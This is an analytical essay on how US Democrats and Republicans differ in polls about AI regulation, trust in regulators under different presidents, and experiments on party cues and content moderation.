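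Polls differ on how far apart Democrats and Republicans are about the pace of AI. In a poll that ran from May 29 to June 1, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Four months later, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. That gap of about 25 points is too large to be explained by chance. The AP-NORC Center (2026) gives margins of error of 4.7 points for its 669 Republicans and 4.3 for its 1,066 Democrats, so the margin on the difference is √(4.7² + 4.3²), or about 6.4 points.

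Republicans may have changed their minds during September, when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown and Trump rejected it. Or the polls may differ because the pollsters used different samples and answer options. To tell which explanation is right, a pollster would need to have asked the same question before and after Trump spoke. Experiments on party cues are better suited to the question.

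AP-NORC also found that large majorities in both parties called it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. The disagreement seems to be over other goals, with Republicans giving more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats giving more to limiting environmental harm.

Only a minority in each party wants to halt AI development entirely. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options, 30 percent said companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that more people preferred slowing down to stopping.

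### Jobs, and what to do about them

The clearest research evidence of a party split over remedies concerns job losses. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada by the political scientist Sophie Borwein and four colleagues. They asked how respondents expected AI to affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, and identified four sets of beliefs.

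These beliefs strongly predicted which policies people wanted. Those who saw AI as a threat preferred measures to delay or stop job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans on some kinds of automation. Those who were optimistic preferred help for workers to adapt, such as retraining and education funding. The beliefs also correlated with existing party preferences, and Borwein and colleagues warn that politicians could easily exploit this. The survey was conducted at a single point in time, so it doesn't show whether people took their views on AI from their party or from the same instincts that led them to the party.

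Some jobs policies have support across party lines. Toscano and Stone found that 76 percent of voters wanted a federal law requiring employers to report layoffs caused by AI, with strong support among both Trump and Harris voters. A reporting rule only adds some paperwork, but for a ban on automation or a large retraining program, lawmakers would have to decide who pays, which the parties already argue about. Voters in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) also said they would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused widespread harm. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, pointed out that people may have in mind a basic income of anywhere from $15,000 to $50,000 a year.

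### Where the gap is small and where it is wide

The figures below are percentages of each party, and the gaps are in points.

| Kind of question | What people said | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | More concerned than excited | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| Worry | More concerned than excited | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 61 | 52 | 9 |
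| Worry | AI may cost me my job or hours | Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| Rules in general | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup | 88 | 79 | 9 |
| Rules in general | Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | 77 | 53 | 24 |
| Named rule | Mandatory safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 72 | 72 | 0 |
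| Named rule | Government test for decision-making AI | Program for Public Consultation, summer 2025 | 81 | 84 | 3 |
| Named rule | Export controls on AI to adversaries | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 61 | 72 | 11 |
| Pace | AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71 | 66 | 5 |
| Pace | AI is developing too fast | Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026 | about 75 | about 50 | about 25 |
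| Remedies for job loss | Slow job losses, or help workers adapt | Dolan, July 2026 | – | – | Follows party |
| Who is in charge | Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | 73 | 8 | 65 |

The widest gaps between the parties are mostly on questions about how things are going now: whether the government has done enough, whether things are moving too fast, and whether another president would do better. The parties nearly agree on questions about specific rules, which don't mention the president. This fits the idea that voters want similar rules but disagree about who should be in charge of them. Annenberg's researchers stress that the 65-point gap over Harris and Trump was the smallest of the eight policy areas they tested. It is still very large, though the gap was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

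The Maryland program and the AI Policy Institute asked about specific rules using opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys online. Pew and AP-NORC recruit respondents at random, which is more reliable. Some of the difference between voters' answers about specific rules and their general opinions may therefore come from how the samples were recruited.

### What the wording does

The AI Policy Institute asked people whether they agreed that the most powerful AI should have an off switch, without saying how the switch would work or what it would cost. Agreeing required no tradeoff, while disagreeing meant accepting a machine that nobody could turn off. The institute's three agree-or-disagree statements of this kind each drew between 82 and 86 percent agreement. When it asked about federal oversight in other formats, support ranged from 59 percent for national-security testing to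 78 percent for mandatory standards. In the question about mandatory standards, respondents chose between no regulation at all and standards that would prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control.

Support for a ban varied even more, depending on the alternative offered. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 percent of voters chose to ban AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, but 21 percent chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory standards.

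The institute reports that only 16 percent of voters would bar states from regulating AI, while 70 percent want states to keep some authority. That 70 percent includes 20 percent who would let states set their own rules indefinitely and 50 percent who would let them do so until Congress passes a law. It is equally fair to group the 50 percent with the 16 percent, which means that 66 percent of voters seem willing to let federal rules take over eventually. This second reading is the relevant one for a bill that combines federal standards with preemption. Toscano and Stone, whose institute has campaigned against preemption, found that 62 percent wanted states to be free to regulate AI, but they did not offer the option of letting states regulate until Congress acts.

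Advocacy groups also choose what to emphasize. In one chart, the AI Policy Institute claims that every oversight measure it tested had the support of more than 65 percent of Republicans. But its fuller list shows that 61 percent of Republicans supported government-led safety standards and 49 percent supported coordinating standards with allies.

The wording that ordinary pollsters use also affects their results. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup (2026) found that 39 percent thought it did more harm than good to society, but 52 percent chose another option Gallup offered, that it did equal amounts of both. Many people evidently hold their opinions about AI weakly enough to choose a middle option when they are given one. When Toscano and Stone showed voters a statement by David Sacks that America must clear away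 red tape to help its AI companies win, 35 percent agreed, 21 percent disagreed and 44 percent did neither.

Pollsters have found conflicting results on whether younger or older people are more worried about the pace of AI. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over, while Fox News and YouGov found that older people were more likely to say AI was moving too fast. Since the age gap can change direction between polls, a party gap of four or five points is weak evidence that Republican and Democratic voters differ.

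Support stayed at about 80 percent or more when Gallup and Quinnipiac named slower development as the tradeoff. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reported that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development even when the alternative was moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. These results partly answer the objection that people would drop their support if they had to give something up. However, these drawbacks affect the country as a whole, and few people notice them in their own lives. None of these polls asked respondents to accept a higher electricity bill or a smaller pension fund in return for safer models.

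### How much voters care

Political scientists call an issue salient when voters rank it among their main concerns. For most of 2026, AI was not salient. The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters around the start of June, and 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues.

AI had become more visible by the autumn, as election ads discussed data centers, company leaders issued warnings and the president argued with them. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), AP-NORC found in mid-October that 35 percent of adults counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85 percent for the economy, 84 for the cost of living, 69 for health care and 64 for the war with Iran. In a Gallup poll that month, 30 percent of registered voters called data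 center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress.

The 6 and 35 percent figures aren't directly comparable, because The Argument limited voters to two issues while AP-NORC let them pick many. The salience of AI probably did rise before the midterms, since people were hearing much more about it, but these polls can't confirm that. It was still low on Election Day. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, leaving roughly 3 in 10 for AI and all other issues combined. Candidates did campaign on AI, but that doesn't mean many people based their vote on it.

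Large majorities for AI safety measures put less pressure on lawmakers because AI is a low priority for voters. A lawmaker who opposes a safety test that 72 percent of Republicans support risks little if almost none of them will remember it at the next election. Voters who did want to punish a party over AI would also have trouble choosing which one. About 4 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party would handle it better. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a third of voters in a spring NBC News poll called both parties inadequate on AI.

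Opinion can change quickly when a theoretical danger becomes real. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 once the Supreme Court did it. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that it would also take a crisis to make voters care about AI.

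## Trust in AI regulation and the party in the White House

In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, Pew asked 3,605 adults how much they trusted the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop reported that 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States at least to some degree. About a third of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats said the same of the European Union. Democrats trusted the European Union more than their own country, so they were evidently not opposed to AI regulators in general.

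The obvious explanation is that the president was a Republican. Democrats were the more trusting party under Joe Biden, which is consistent with this explanation.

### The gap reversed

In April 2023, a Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to have confidence in the government to regulate AI properly. Ipsos' *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023) reports a wider gap in a June survey that asked 1,023 adults whether they trusted the federal government to regulate AI. In August 2024, near the end of Biden's term, Pew asked about confidence in the government to regulate AI, and it repeated the question in February 2026, 13 months into Trump's second term. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) gives the August 2024 results.

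| Survey | President | Answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | More trusting party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April 2023 | Biden | Some or a great deal of confidence | 50 | 31 | Democrats, by 19 points |
| Ipsos, June 2023 | Biden | Do not trust the government | 53 | 88 | Democrats, by 35 |
| McClain and colleagues, August 2024 | Biden | Little or no confidence | 54 | 70 | Democrats, by 16 |
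| Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | Trump | Trust the US a lot or some | 36 | 54 | Republicans, by 18 |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Trump | Little or no confidence | 74 | 61 | Republicans, by 13 |

Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys are the best evidence because they used the same question. The gap between the parties reversed, from 16 points in 2024 to 13 points in the other direction in 2026. Democrats' views shifted more than twice as much as Republicans'.

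The levels of trust in the other surveys are not comparable, because the questions and answer options differed. In March 2025, 44 percent of all adults said they trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI. The other questions were about the U.S. government. According to the full results from Pew Research Center (2026), 29 percent had at least some confidence in the government in August 2024, and 25 percent did in February 2026. Public trust probably did not rise by 15 points and then fall by 19. The direction of the party gap is more reliable, since it was the same in all three surveys under Biden and in both under Trump.

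Winning the White House makes a party's voters less doubtful about AI regulation, but most of them still lack confidence in it. This was true of 54 percent of Democrats under Biden and 61 percent of Republicans under Trump.

*Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters online on September 15 and 16. Among Republicans, 77 percent approved of Trump's job performance, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42 percent weren't sure. Among Democrats, 4 percent approved of his AI policy. The poll suggests one reason for Republicans' doubts. When asked about their own priorities, 73 percent of Republicans chose safety over innovation, but more of them thought Trump put innovation first (42 percent) than safety (28 percent).

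### How trust in the rest of government moves

Trust in other parts of the federal government also follows the presidency, usually much more closely. According to Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* (2025), overall trust hardly changed between September 2024 and September 2025 because large, opposite changes among Republicans and Democrats canceled out. Republicans' trust in the executive branch rose by 83 points to 92 percent, while 4 percent of Democrats trusted it in 2025. Republicans' trust in the government to handle international problems rose from 20 to 84 percent over the same period, according to Gallup figures reported in the Washington Examiner's *Public trust in the government at one of its lowest points*.

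Gallup's question about whether the government can handle domestic problems is a closer match for AI regulation. Republicans' trust on this question rose by 57 points and Democrats' fell by at least 56, so the party gap swung by at least 113 points, about four times as much as on AI. Some of the difference arises because Gallup reports independents separately, while Pew groups those who lean toward a party with that party, and leaners tend to be less partisan. Pew also asked whether the government would regulate effectively, and a voter who likes the president can still doubt that officials understand the technology.

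Gallup's long-running polling suggests that most of the change in trust in government has come from supporters of the party out of the White House. The share of them who trusted the government on domestic problems fell from 54 percent in the 1970s to an average of 18 percent this decade, while the share among supporters of the president's party barely moved, from 70 to 71 percent. Trust in AI regulation also shifted more among supporters of the party that lost the presidency.

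But the pattern isn't universal. Pew asked people in 2019, under Trump, and in 2023, under Biden, whether they worried about how the government used their personal data. Tech Brew (2023) reported that the worried share of Republicans rose from 63 to 77 percent, while the share of Democrats stayed at around 65 percent, apparently no lower under a president from their own party.

Vaccines are another exception. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (September 2026) reported that trust in federal information had fallen since 2024 on a range of major issues. According to Fortune (2026), the parties differed substantially on every issue in the survey except vaccine safety and recommendations, where about six in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents had little or no trust in that information. The absence of a party gap may therefore not mean that an AI testing body has succeeded, since the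 gap can also close when both parties stop trusting the agency.

Americans trust their state governments more than the federal government. Gallup found that 59 percent trusted their state to handle its problems, including 68 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans, while 38 percent trusted the federal government to handle domestic problems. The similar national figures for the two parties hide some partisanship, since Texas Republicans and California Democrats each have a state government run by their own party. Still, replacing state AI laws with federal ones would move power to a level of government that fewer Americans trust.

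### Trust in AI, in the companies and in the regulators

A person may like AI, distrust the companies that build it and think the government is incapable of regulating them. Poll questions about "trust in AI" can mix these attitudes together.

In 2023, Republicans and Democrats differed in their trust in the federal government much more than in their trust in AI companies. In an Ipsos poll that year, 86 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats did not trust AI companies to develop the technology responsibly, a difference within the margin of error. The partisan gap in trust in the federal government was 35 points. Pew also found almost no partisan difference over companies in 2024, when 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

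By February 2026 the parties had also diverged on the companies. The share without confidence in them had fallen to 53 percent among Republicans and risen to 65 percent among Democrats, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Among all adults it was still 59 percent. The president doesn't run these companies, so a change of president should not affect trust in them directly. Democrats may have come to see the companies as Trump's allies, or Republicans may have been warming to AI in general. The Washington Times (2026) described a survey on company reputations in which 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year.

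The party gap in trust swung by 13 points for companies and 29 points for the government. If the 13 points reflect a general change in how the parties feel about AI, that change could account for nearly half of the 29-point swing, and the rest would reflect views of the government itself.

People can also distrust the regulator and still support regulation. In May 2023, under a Democratic president, 50 percent of Republicans favored a new federal agency for AI, according to Morning Consult's *The AI Regulations Backed by Both Democrats and Republicans* (2023). In the Ipsos poll a month later, 88 percent of Republicans distrusted the federal government to regulate AI. Similarly, the Star-Telegram reported that 76 percent of Democrats in a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll favored a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, compared with 64 percent of Republicans.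 Trump's administration would have carried out the reviews, but the question didn't mention him, and Democrats might have answered differently if it had.

People may also want somebody else to regulate AI. In October 2026 the progressive polling project Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to do so. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 48 percent chose independent experts outside government and industry, 33 percent chose a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, and 21 percent chose AI companies, while 17 percent trusted nobody on the list. But someone has to appoint and pay independent experts, and if the president does it, people are likely to have the same doubts about them.

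### How far policy followed the president

Voters who lost confidence in 2025 could point to real changes in policy. On October 30, 2023, Biden had signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the federal government's only general reporting requirement for frontier developers. The requirement had little protection because the Commerce Department never finished the rule it had proposed to make the reports regular.

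In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI and changed its stated purpose more than its testing. CAISI continued to test models that companies volunteered, and kept the focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its new emphasis on American innovation can still affect which risks the staff study and whether they recommend anything that would slow a company down. But a voter who heard only that Trump had abolished the AI Safety Institute would not know that much of its work continued.

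Trump went further in December 2025, when his order against state AI laws threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of some broadband money. Biden had done nothing similar. The order couldn't preempt any state law by itself, but it made state lawmakers weigh the cost of a lawsuit.

In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration moved back toward overseeing AI. An order on June 2 asked developers to submit their models voluntarily so that the government could review them for security risks. The AI Safety Institute had done similar reviews under Biden, but the public could not see how the new ones would work. On September 9 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the review framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies for AI rules. Keeping the framework secret may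 protect companies' designs, but it leaves voters little basis for judging the reviews except their opinion of the president.

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

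On December 3, the task force and the companies set the Accord's first deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, said they covered four central goals of a "nonbinding" agreement. By December 31, each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing that date. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

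All of the signatories except SpaceX had made voluntary safety commitments to Biden in 2023. Like the Accord, those commitments covered testing by outsiders and had no penalties. The Accord adds deadlines and a role for company boards, which could make it more demanding if the auditors get real access and can publish their findings. Very little will have changed if the companies choose compliant auditors and nobody sees the results.

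On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence." The order did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in November. The new name is easy to confuse with what researchers call superintelligence, since the government's term covers all AI, including spam filters. If pollsters start asking whether people trust the government to regulate "Super Intelligence," the answers won't be comparable with earlier ones about AI.

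AI policy therefore changed with the presidency in January 2025, but it matched the president's party less closely afterward. The Republican president who ended a reporting requirement later asked companies for tests and audits. If Democrats' distrust was mainly a reaction to weaker oversight, some of their confidence should have returned in the second half of 2026. Pew's February survey came too early to show whether it did.

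Autumn polls show little sign of a recovery, but they measured opinion of Trump himself. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that a majority of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI in a survey conducted from October 1 to 5, just after the Accord. People trusted Democrats only slightly more than Republicans on the issue. Most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought both the administration and Congress took the risks of AI too lightly, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

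### Why two surveys cannot prove the cause

Between August 2024 and February 2026, the presidency passed from one party to the other, and the party with more trust in AI regulation also switched. The change of president probably caused the shift in trust, at least in part, but Pew's published figures come from separate samples at two dates, and other explanations are possible.

Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. Pew's 2026 survey had a margin of error of 1.6 points for all 5,119 adults. About 46 percent of adults were Republicans or leaned Republican, and 49 percent were Democrats or leaned Democratic, so the margin for either party was roughly 2.4 points. If the 2024 survey was about as large, the margin for a change between the two surveys was around 3.4 points (2.4 × √2), far smaller than the changes of 9 and 20 points.

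The makeup of the parties may also have changed. Suppose nobody changed their mind about AI regulation, but some distrustful people stopped calling themselves Republicans. Out of every 100 Republicans in 2024, 70 lacked confidence. For departures alone to lower that share to 61 percent, 23 of the 70 would have had to leave (leaving 47 out of 77). Out of every 100 Democrats, 27 of the 46 who did not lack confidence would have had to leave. Party loyalties rarely change that much in 18 months, so most of the change must have come from people who changed their minds, but smaller movements between the parties could account for a few points.

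By 2026, many more Americans were using chatbots and AI models had become much more capable, but those changes affected everyone and would be expected to push Republicans and Democrats in the same direction. The change of president affected the parties differently, so it could explain why they moved in opposite directions. Trends that began earlier might also explain it. Democrats' general worry about AI, for example, was already rising under Biden. Confidence in the government was measured only twice, so nobody can tell how much of the shift was under way before the election.

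Even if Trump's return did cause the shift, there is more than one possible reason. Some Democrats may distrust any regulator that a Republican runs, while others may have concluded from the revocation of Biden's order that the government was doing less. The distinction matters for anyone designing an AI law, because better policy could win back only the second group. The party gap was already 18 points in the March 2025 survey. Trump had revoked Biden's order by then, but the change to CAISI and the order against state laws came later. Few voters would have followed the revocation closely, so a simple reaction to the new president is somewhat more likely.

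A panel study, which interviews the same people more than once, would show who changed their mind and whether people who switched parties account for any of the movement. Interviews every few months would also show whether confidence fell right after the inauguration or only after particular decisions. Pew already draws the sample for each survey from a standing panel of randomly recruited adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Methodology*). Some of them probably answered the confidence question in both 2024 and 2026, so Pew could compare their answers directly.

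Panels have their own weaknesses. After refusals and dropouts, only about 3 percent of the people Pew tried to recruit answered the 2026 survey, and people who distrust institutions may be the least willing to join. A panel also can't separate the president's effect from that of everything else that happened in the same months. Democrats will take over Congress in January 2027 while Trump stays in office, which will provide a partial test. If Democratic respondents' confidence in the government to regulate AI rises before any policy changes, that would suggest they care about which party holds power in Washington generally, and not only about who is president.

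## Experiments on party labels and opinion

An experiment can isolate the influence of a party or its leader, which polls taken before and after an election cannot. In a party-cue experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to groups and ask everyone about the same policy, but vary what each group reads about who supports it. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so the difference in their average support is the effect of the cue.

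### Following a leader in either direction

Republican voters who agree with Republican leaders may be following the party, or they may just be conservative. Trump made it easier to tell which, because he had taken both sides of several issues. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used his real statements as cues. *Does political party trump ideology?*, an account from the researchers' university, BYU, describes a survey of 1,300 Americans split into three groups. The control group answered questions such as whether to raise the minimum wage above $10 an hour, with no mention of Trump. A second group first read that Trump had taken the liberal position on each issue, and a third read that he had taken the conservative one.

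When people read that Trump held a position, many moved toward it. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him. So were self-described conservatives, even when he endorsed a liberal policy.

In a later version of the experiment, reported in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope (2023) asked 978 people in the autumn of 2018 how much they cared about 20 issues. Several weeks later they asked for opinions on those issues, with or without a cue about Trump's position. They scored support for the liberal position as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0. Suppose that, on the minimum wage, Republicans averaged −0.40 without a cue and −0.18 after reading that Trump favored an increase. The effect of the cue would be 0.22, equivalent to 11 in every 100 people switching from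 opposition to support, or 22 moving from opposition to "don't know."

These were the actual effects on Republicans, averaged over all the issues, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. Positive numbers are moves in a liberal direction.

| How much the respondent cared about the issue | Trump takes the liberal position | Trump takes the conservative position |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | +0.32 (0.17 to 0.46) | −0.06 (−0.20 to 0.08) |
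| Very much | +0.22 (0.13 to 0.31) | −0.18 (−0.27 to −0.10) |

Republicans who cared about an issue were harder to move against their party's usual position and easier to move toward it. The intervals overlap, so the exact differences are uncertain. Every cue came from Trump, an unusual politician, and Barber and Pope concede that they can't tell whether people were following him or the Republican Party.

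### When arguments still matter

Party cues are most worrying if they make people stop listening to reasons. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) tested for this in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, using two issues, immigration and drilling for oil and gas. They varied the strength of the arguments on each side and what respondents read about the parties. Some respondents read nothing about the parties, some read that each party had members on both sides, and some read that the parties were far apart, with most members of each party in agreement.

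People tended to favor the side with the stronger argument when they had no party information or when the parties were internally divided. When the parties were far apart, people followed their own party even if its argument was weaker, and they were more confident in the resulting opinions. The Niskanen Center calls this one of the best demonstrations that conflict among political leaders shapes public opinion.

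This is probably the most useful experiment for people who want to keep AI safety out of party competition, because it supports the claim that voters stop weighing evidence once the parties take sides. It also limits that claim, since a cue from a divided party did little harm to people's judgment. Republicans are still divided over AI, and Hawley and Sacks disagree strongly about whether companies need rules. Barber and Pope cite a 2020 study by Agadjanian that similarly found that conflicting messages from within a party weakened its influence on voters.

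The kind of bipartisan support may also matter. In an experiment about an energy law, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, examined partisan motivated reasoning, the habit of interpreting information to suit one's party. Asking people to form an accurate opinion changed how much they did this. So did describing the law as supported by some members of each party, but describing a consensus of both parties did not. One possible reason is that a split within each party leaves voters without a party line to follow. An AI bill with a few sponsors from each party may do as much to make voters think as the full support of both parties that advocates often hope for.

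### When voters suspect the party's motives

Voters often hear why a party took a position as well as what it is. Robison (2021), in *Partisan influence in suspicious times*, ran three experiments in 2018 and 2019 with about 5,050 Republicans and Democrats. Participants read a news story about privatizing air traffic control or changing state taxes. One version left out the parties. A second reported that the participant's own party backed the change and the other party opposed it. A third added that interest groups or companies that would benefit had lobbied the participant's party or given it money.

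The party's endorsement raised support by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. Mentioning the lobbying roughly halved that effect. In the third experiment, Robison varied who had given the money. The endorsement lost some of its effect even when the money came from the party's traditional allies, whom Robison had expected partisans might forgive. Among Republicans, the endorsement lost 12 points of its effect when the money came from companies and 8 when it came from labor unions. Among Democrats, it lost 5 points when the money came from unions.

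Readers of the lobbying story still expected about as much good from the policy as other readers did. They seem to have objected to how their party had reached its position, not only to the position itself. In the first two experiments, some participants instead read that the party had consulted experts and the public, which generally strengthened the endorsement's effect.

The lobbying story had no clear effect in a fourth experiment, in September 2020. The endorsement added 12 points without the story and 10 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Robison suggests that people were more willing to defend their side during a presidential campaign. With all four experiments combined, the story still cut the endorsement's effect in half, from 8 points to 4.

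AI companies and their investors spend heavily on elections, so opponents of almost any party position on AI can tell this kind of story. Such a story may make Republicans less willing to follow a leader who sides with the industry, and Democrats less willing to follow one who backs a bill that Anthropic or OpenAI favors. But the fourth experiment suggests that these stories work least during campaigns, which is when candidates mostly tell them.

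### Disagreement over content moderation

Content moderation is an issue on which the parties have already divided. The easy explanation is that people want platforms to remove lies that hurt their own side and leave the rest. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, compared this explanation with two others:

- A *fact gap* means that Republicans and Democrats disagree about which posts are false.
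- A *preference gap* means that they disagree about whether platforms should remove falsehoods, even when they agree that a post is false.
- *Party promotion* means that people want to keep falsehoods that help their own party and remove those that hurt it.

The researchers surveyed 1,120 Republicans and Democrats in the summer of 2021, using a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits at random. They left out independents because they have no party to promote. Each respondent saw two false headlines in random order, one that suited their party and one that suited the other. The headlines came from a set of 18 that the website Snopes had rated false. One said that Biden had broken his own mask mandate hours after signing it. The researchers told respondents that fact checkers had found each headline false, to minimize disagreement over whether it was true. They then asked whether the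 platform should remove the headline, whether removal would be censorship, and whether the respondent would report it as harmful.

The share of respondents who wanted the platform to remove the headline depended much more on their party than on whom the headline favored.

| | Headline favors the other party | Headline favors own party |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 64% |
| Republicans | 34% | 34% |

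The preference gap, the difference between the rows, was 41 points for headlines that favored the other party. Party promotion, the difference between the columns, was 11 points among Democrats and absent among Republicans. Across both kinds of headline, 65 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats thought removing the headline would be censorship, and 27 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats would have reported it as harmful.

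Some of the fact gap remained after the warning. Respondents still rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate, and those in both parties were more likely to believe the ones that suited them. Appel and colleagues therefore checked their results in three ways.

The researchers first looked only at people who had rated the headline as inaccurate. Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. Because people who accept a fact check may differ from those who don't, the researchers then included everyone but used only the eight headlines that both parties found similarly inaccurate. The gap in support for removal remained.

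The third check was a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through an intermediate step, here belief in the headline. Democrats were about 10 points less likely to want a headline removed if it favored their party. About 6.5 of those points arose because they were more likely to believe the headline, leaving about 4 for party promotion. The method assumes that no unmeasured trait affects both belief and the wish to remove a headline, but the researchers estimate that fairly large violations of this assumption would not overturn the result. By contrast, belief in the headlines explained very little of the preference gap.

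The experiment doesn't show where the preference gap comes from, because researchers can assign headlines at random but not party membership. Republicans may value free speech online more highly, or they may have been influenced by years of their leaders' speeches about censorship. An earlier study by Lindner and Nosek, which Appel and colleagues cite, found Democrats more protective of free speech than Republicans, which is one reason to suspect the speeches. If the speeches are the cause, repeated party cues could eventually produce what looks in a survey like a difference in values. The headlines were also all political attacks, and clicking a button in a survey takes less effort than reporting a real post.

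Experiments on other kinds of posts had similar results. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies many features of a case to estimate how much each one affects the decision. Its 2,564 respondents judged posts that denied an election result, the Holocaust or climate change, or that opposed vaccines. Most respondents preferred to remove harmful misinformation, especially if it had severe consequences or the user had posted misinformation before. Republicans were less willing to remove posts on all four subjects, and the gap was about 30 points even on Holocaust denial, which is not a Republican position. But the political party of the person posting made little or no difference to respondents' decisions.

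Republicans and Democrats also largely agree about which posts are the worst. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, collected 12 decisions about hate speech from each of 3,357 people. Democrats wanted to censor more of it, but members of both parties generally ranked it the same way by target, source and severity. Democrats overestimated how willing Republicans were to censor speech that targets white people, and Republicans underestimated how willing Democrats were to censor it.

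This resembles a disagreement between two officials who read the same test of an AI model but set different thresholds for delaying its release. Lawmakers can bargain over a threshold, but they would find it much harder to write a common rule if each party wanted to protect different victims. It helps if each side knows that the other has a similar ranking, but evidently many people don't know this.

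### Experiments that involve AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) reports a June 2024 experiment on whether blaming one party for misusing AI would make regulation a partisan issue. The participants, recruited online, were 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. Some read that Democratic candidates had used AI to deceive voters, others read the same about Republican candidates, and a control group read nothing.

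Partisans saw the deception as a breach of the rules, even when their own party was responsible, but they didn't think less of the party. The researchers also asked whether the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately and remain forbidden for now. In the control group, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats agreed. Reading about deception by either party significantly raised support among Democrats.

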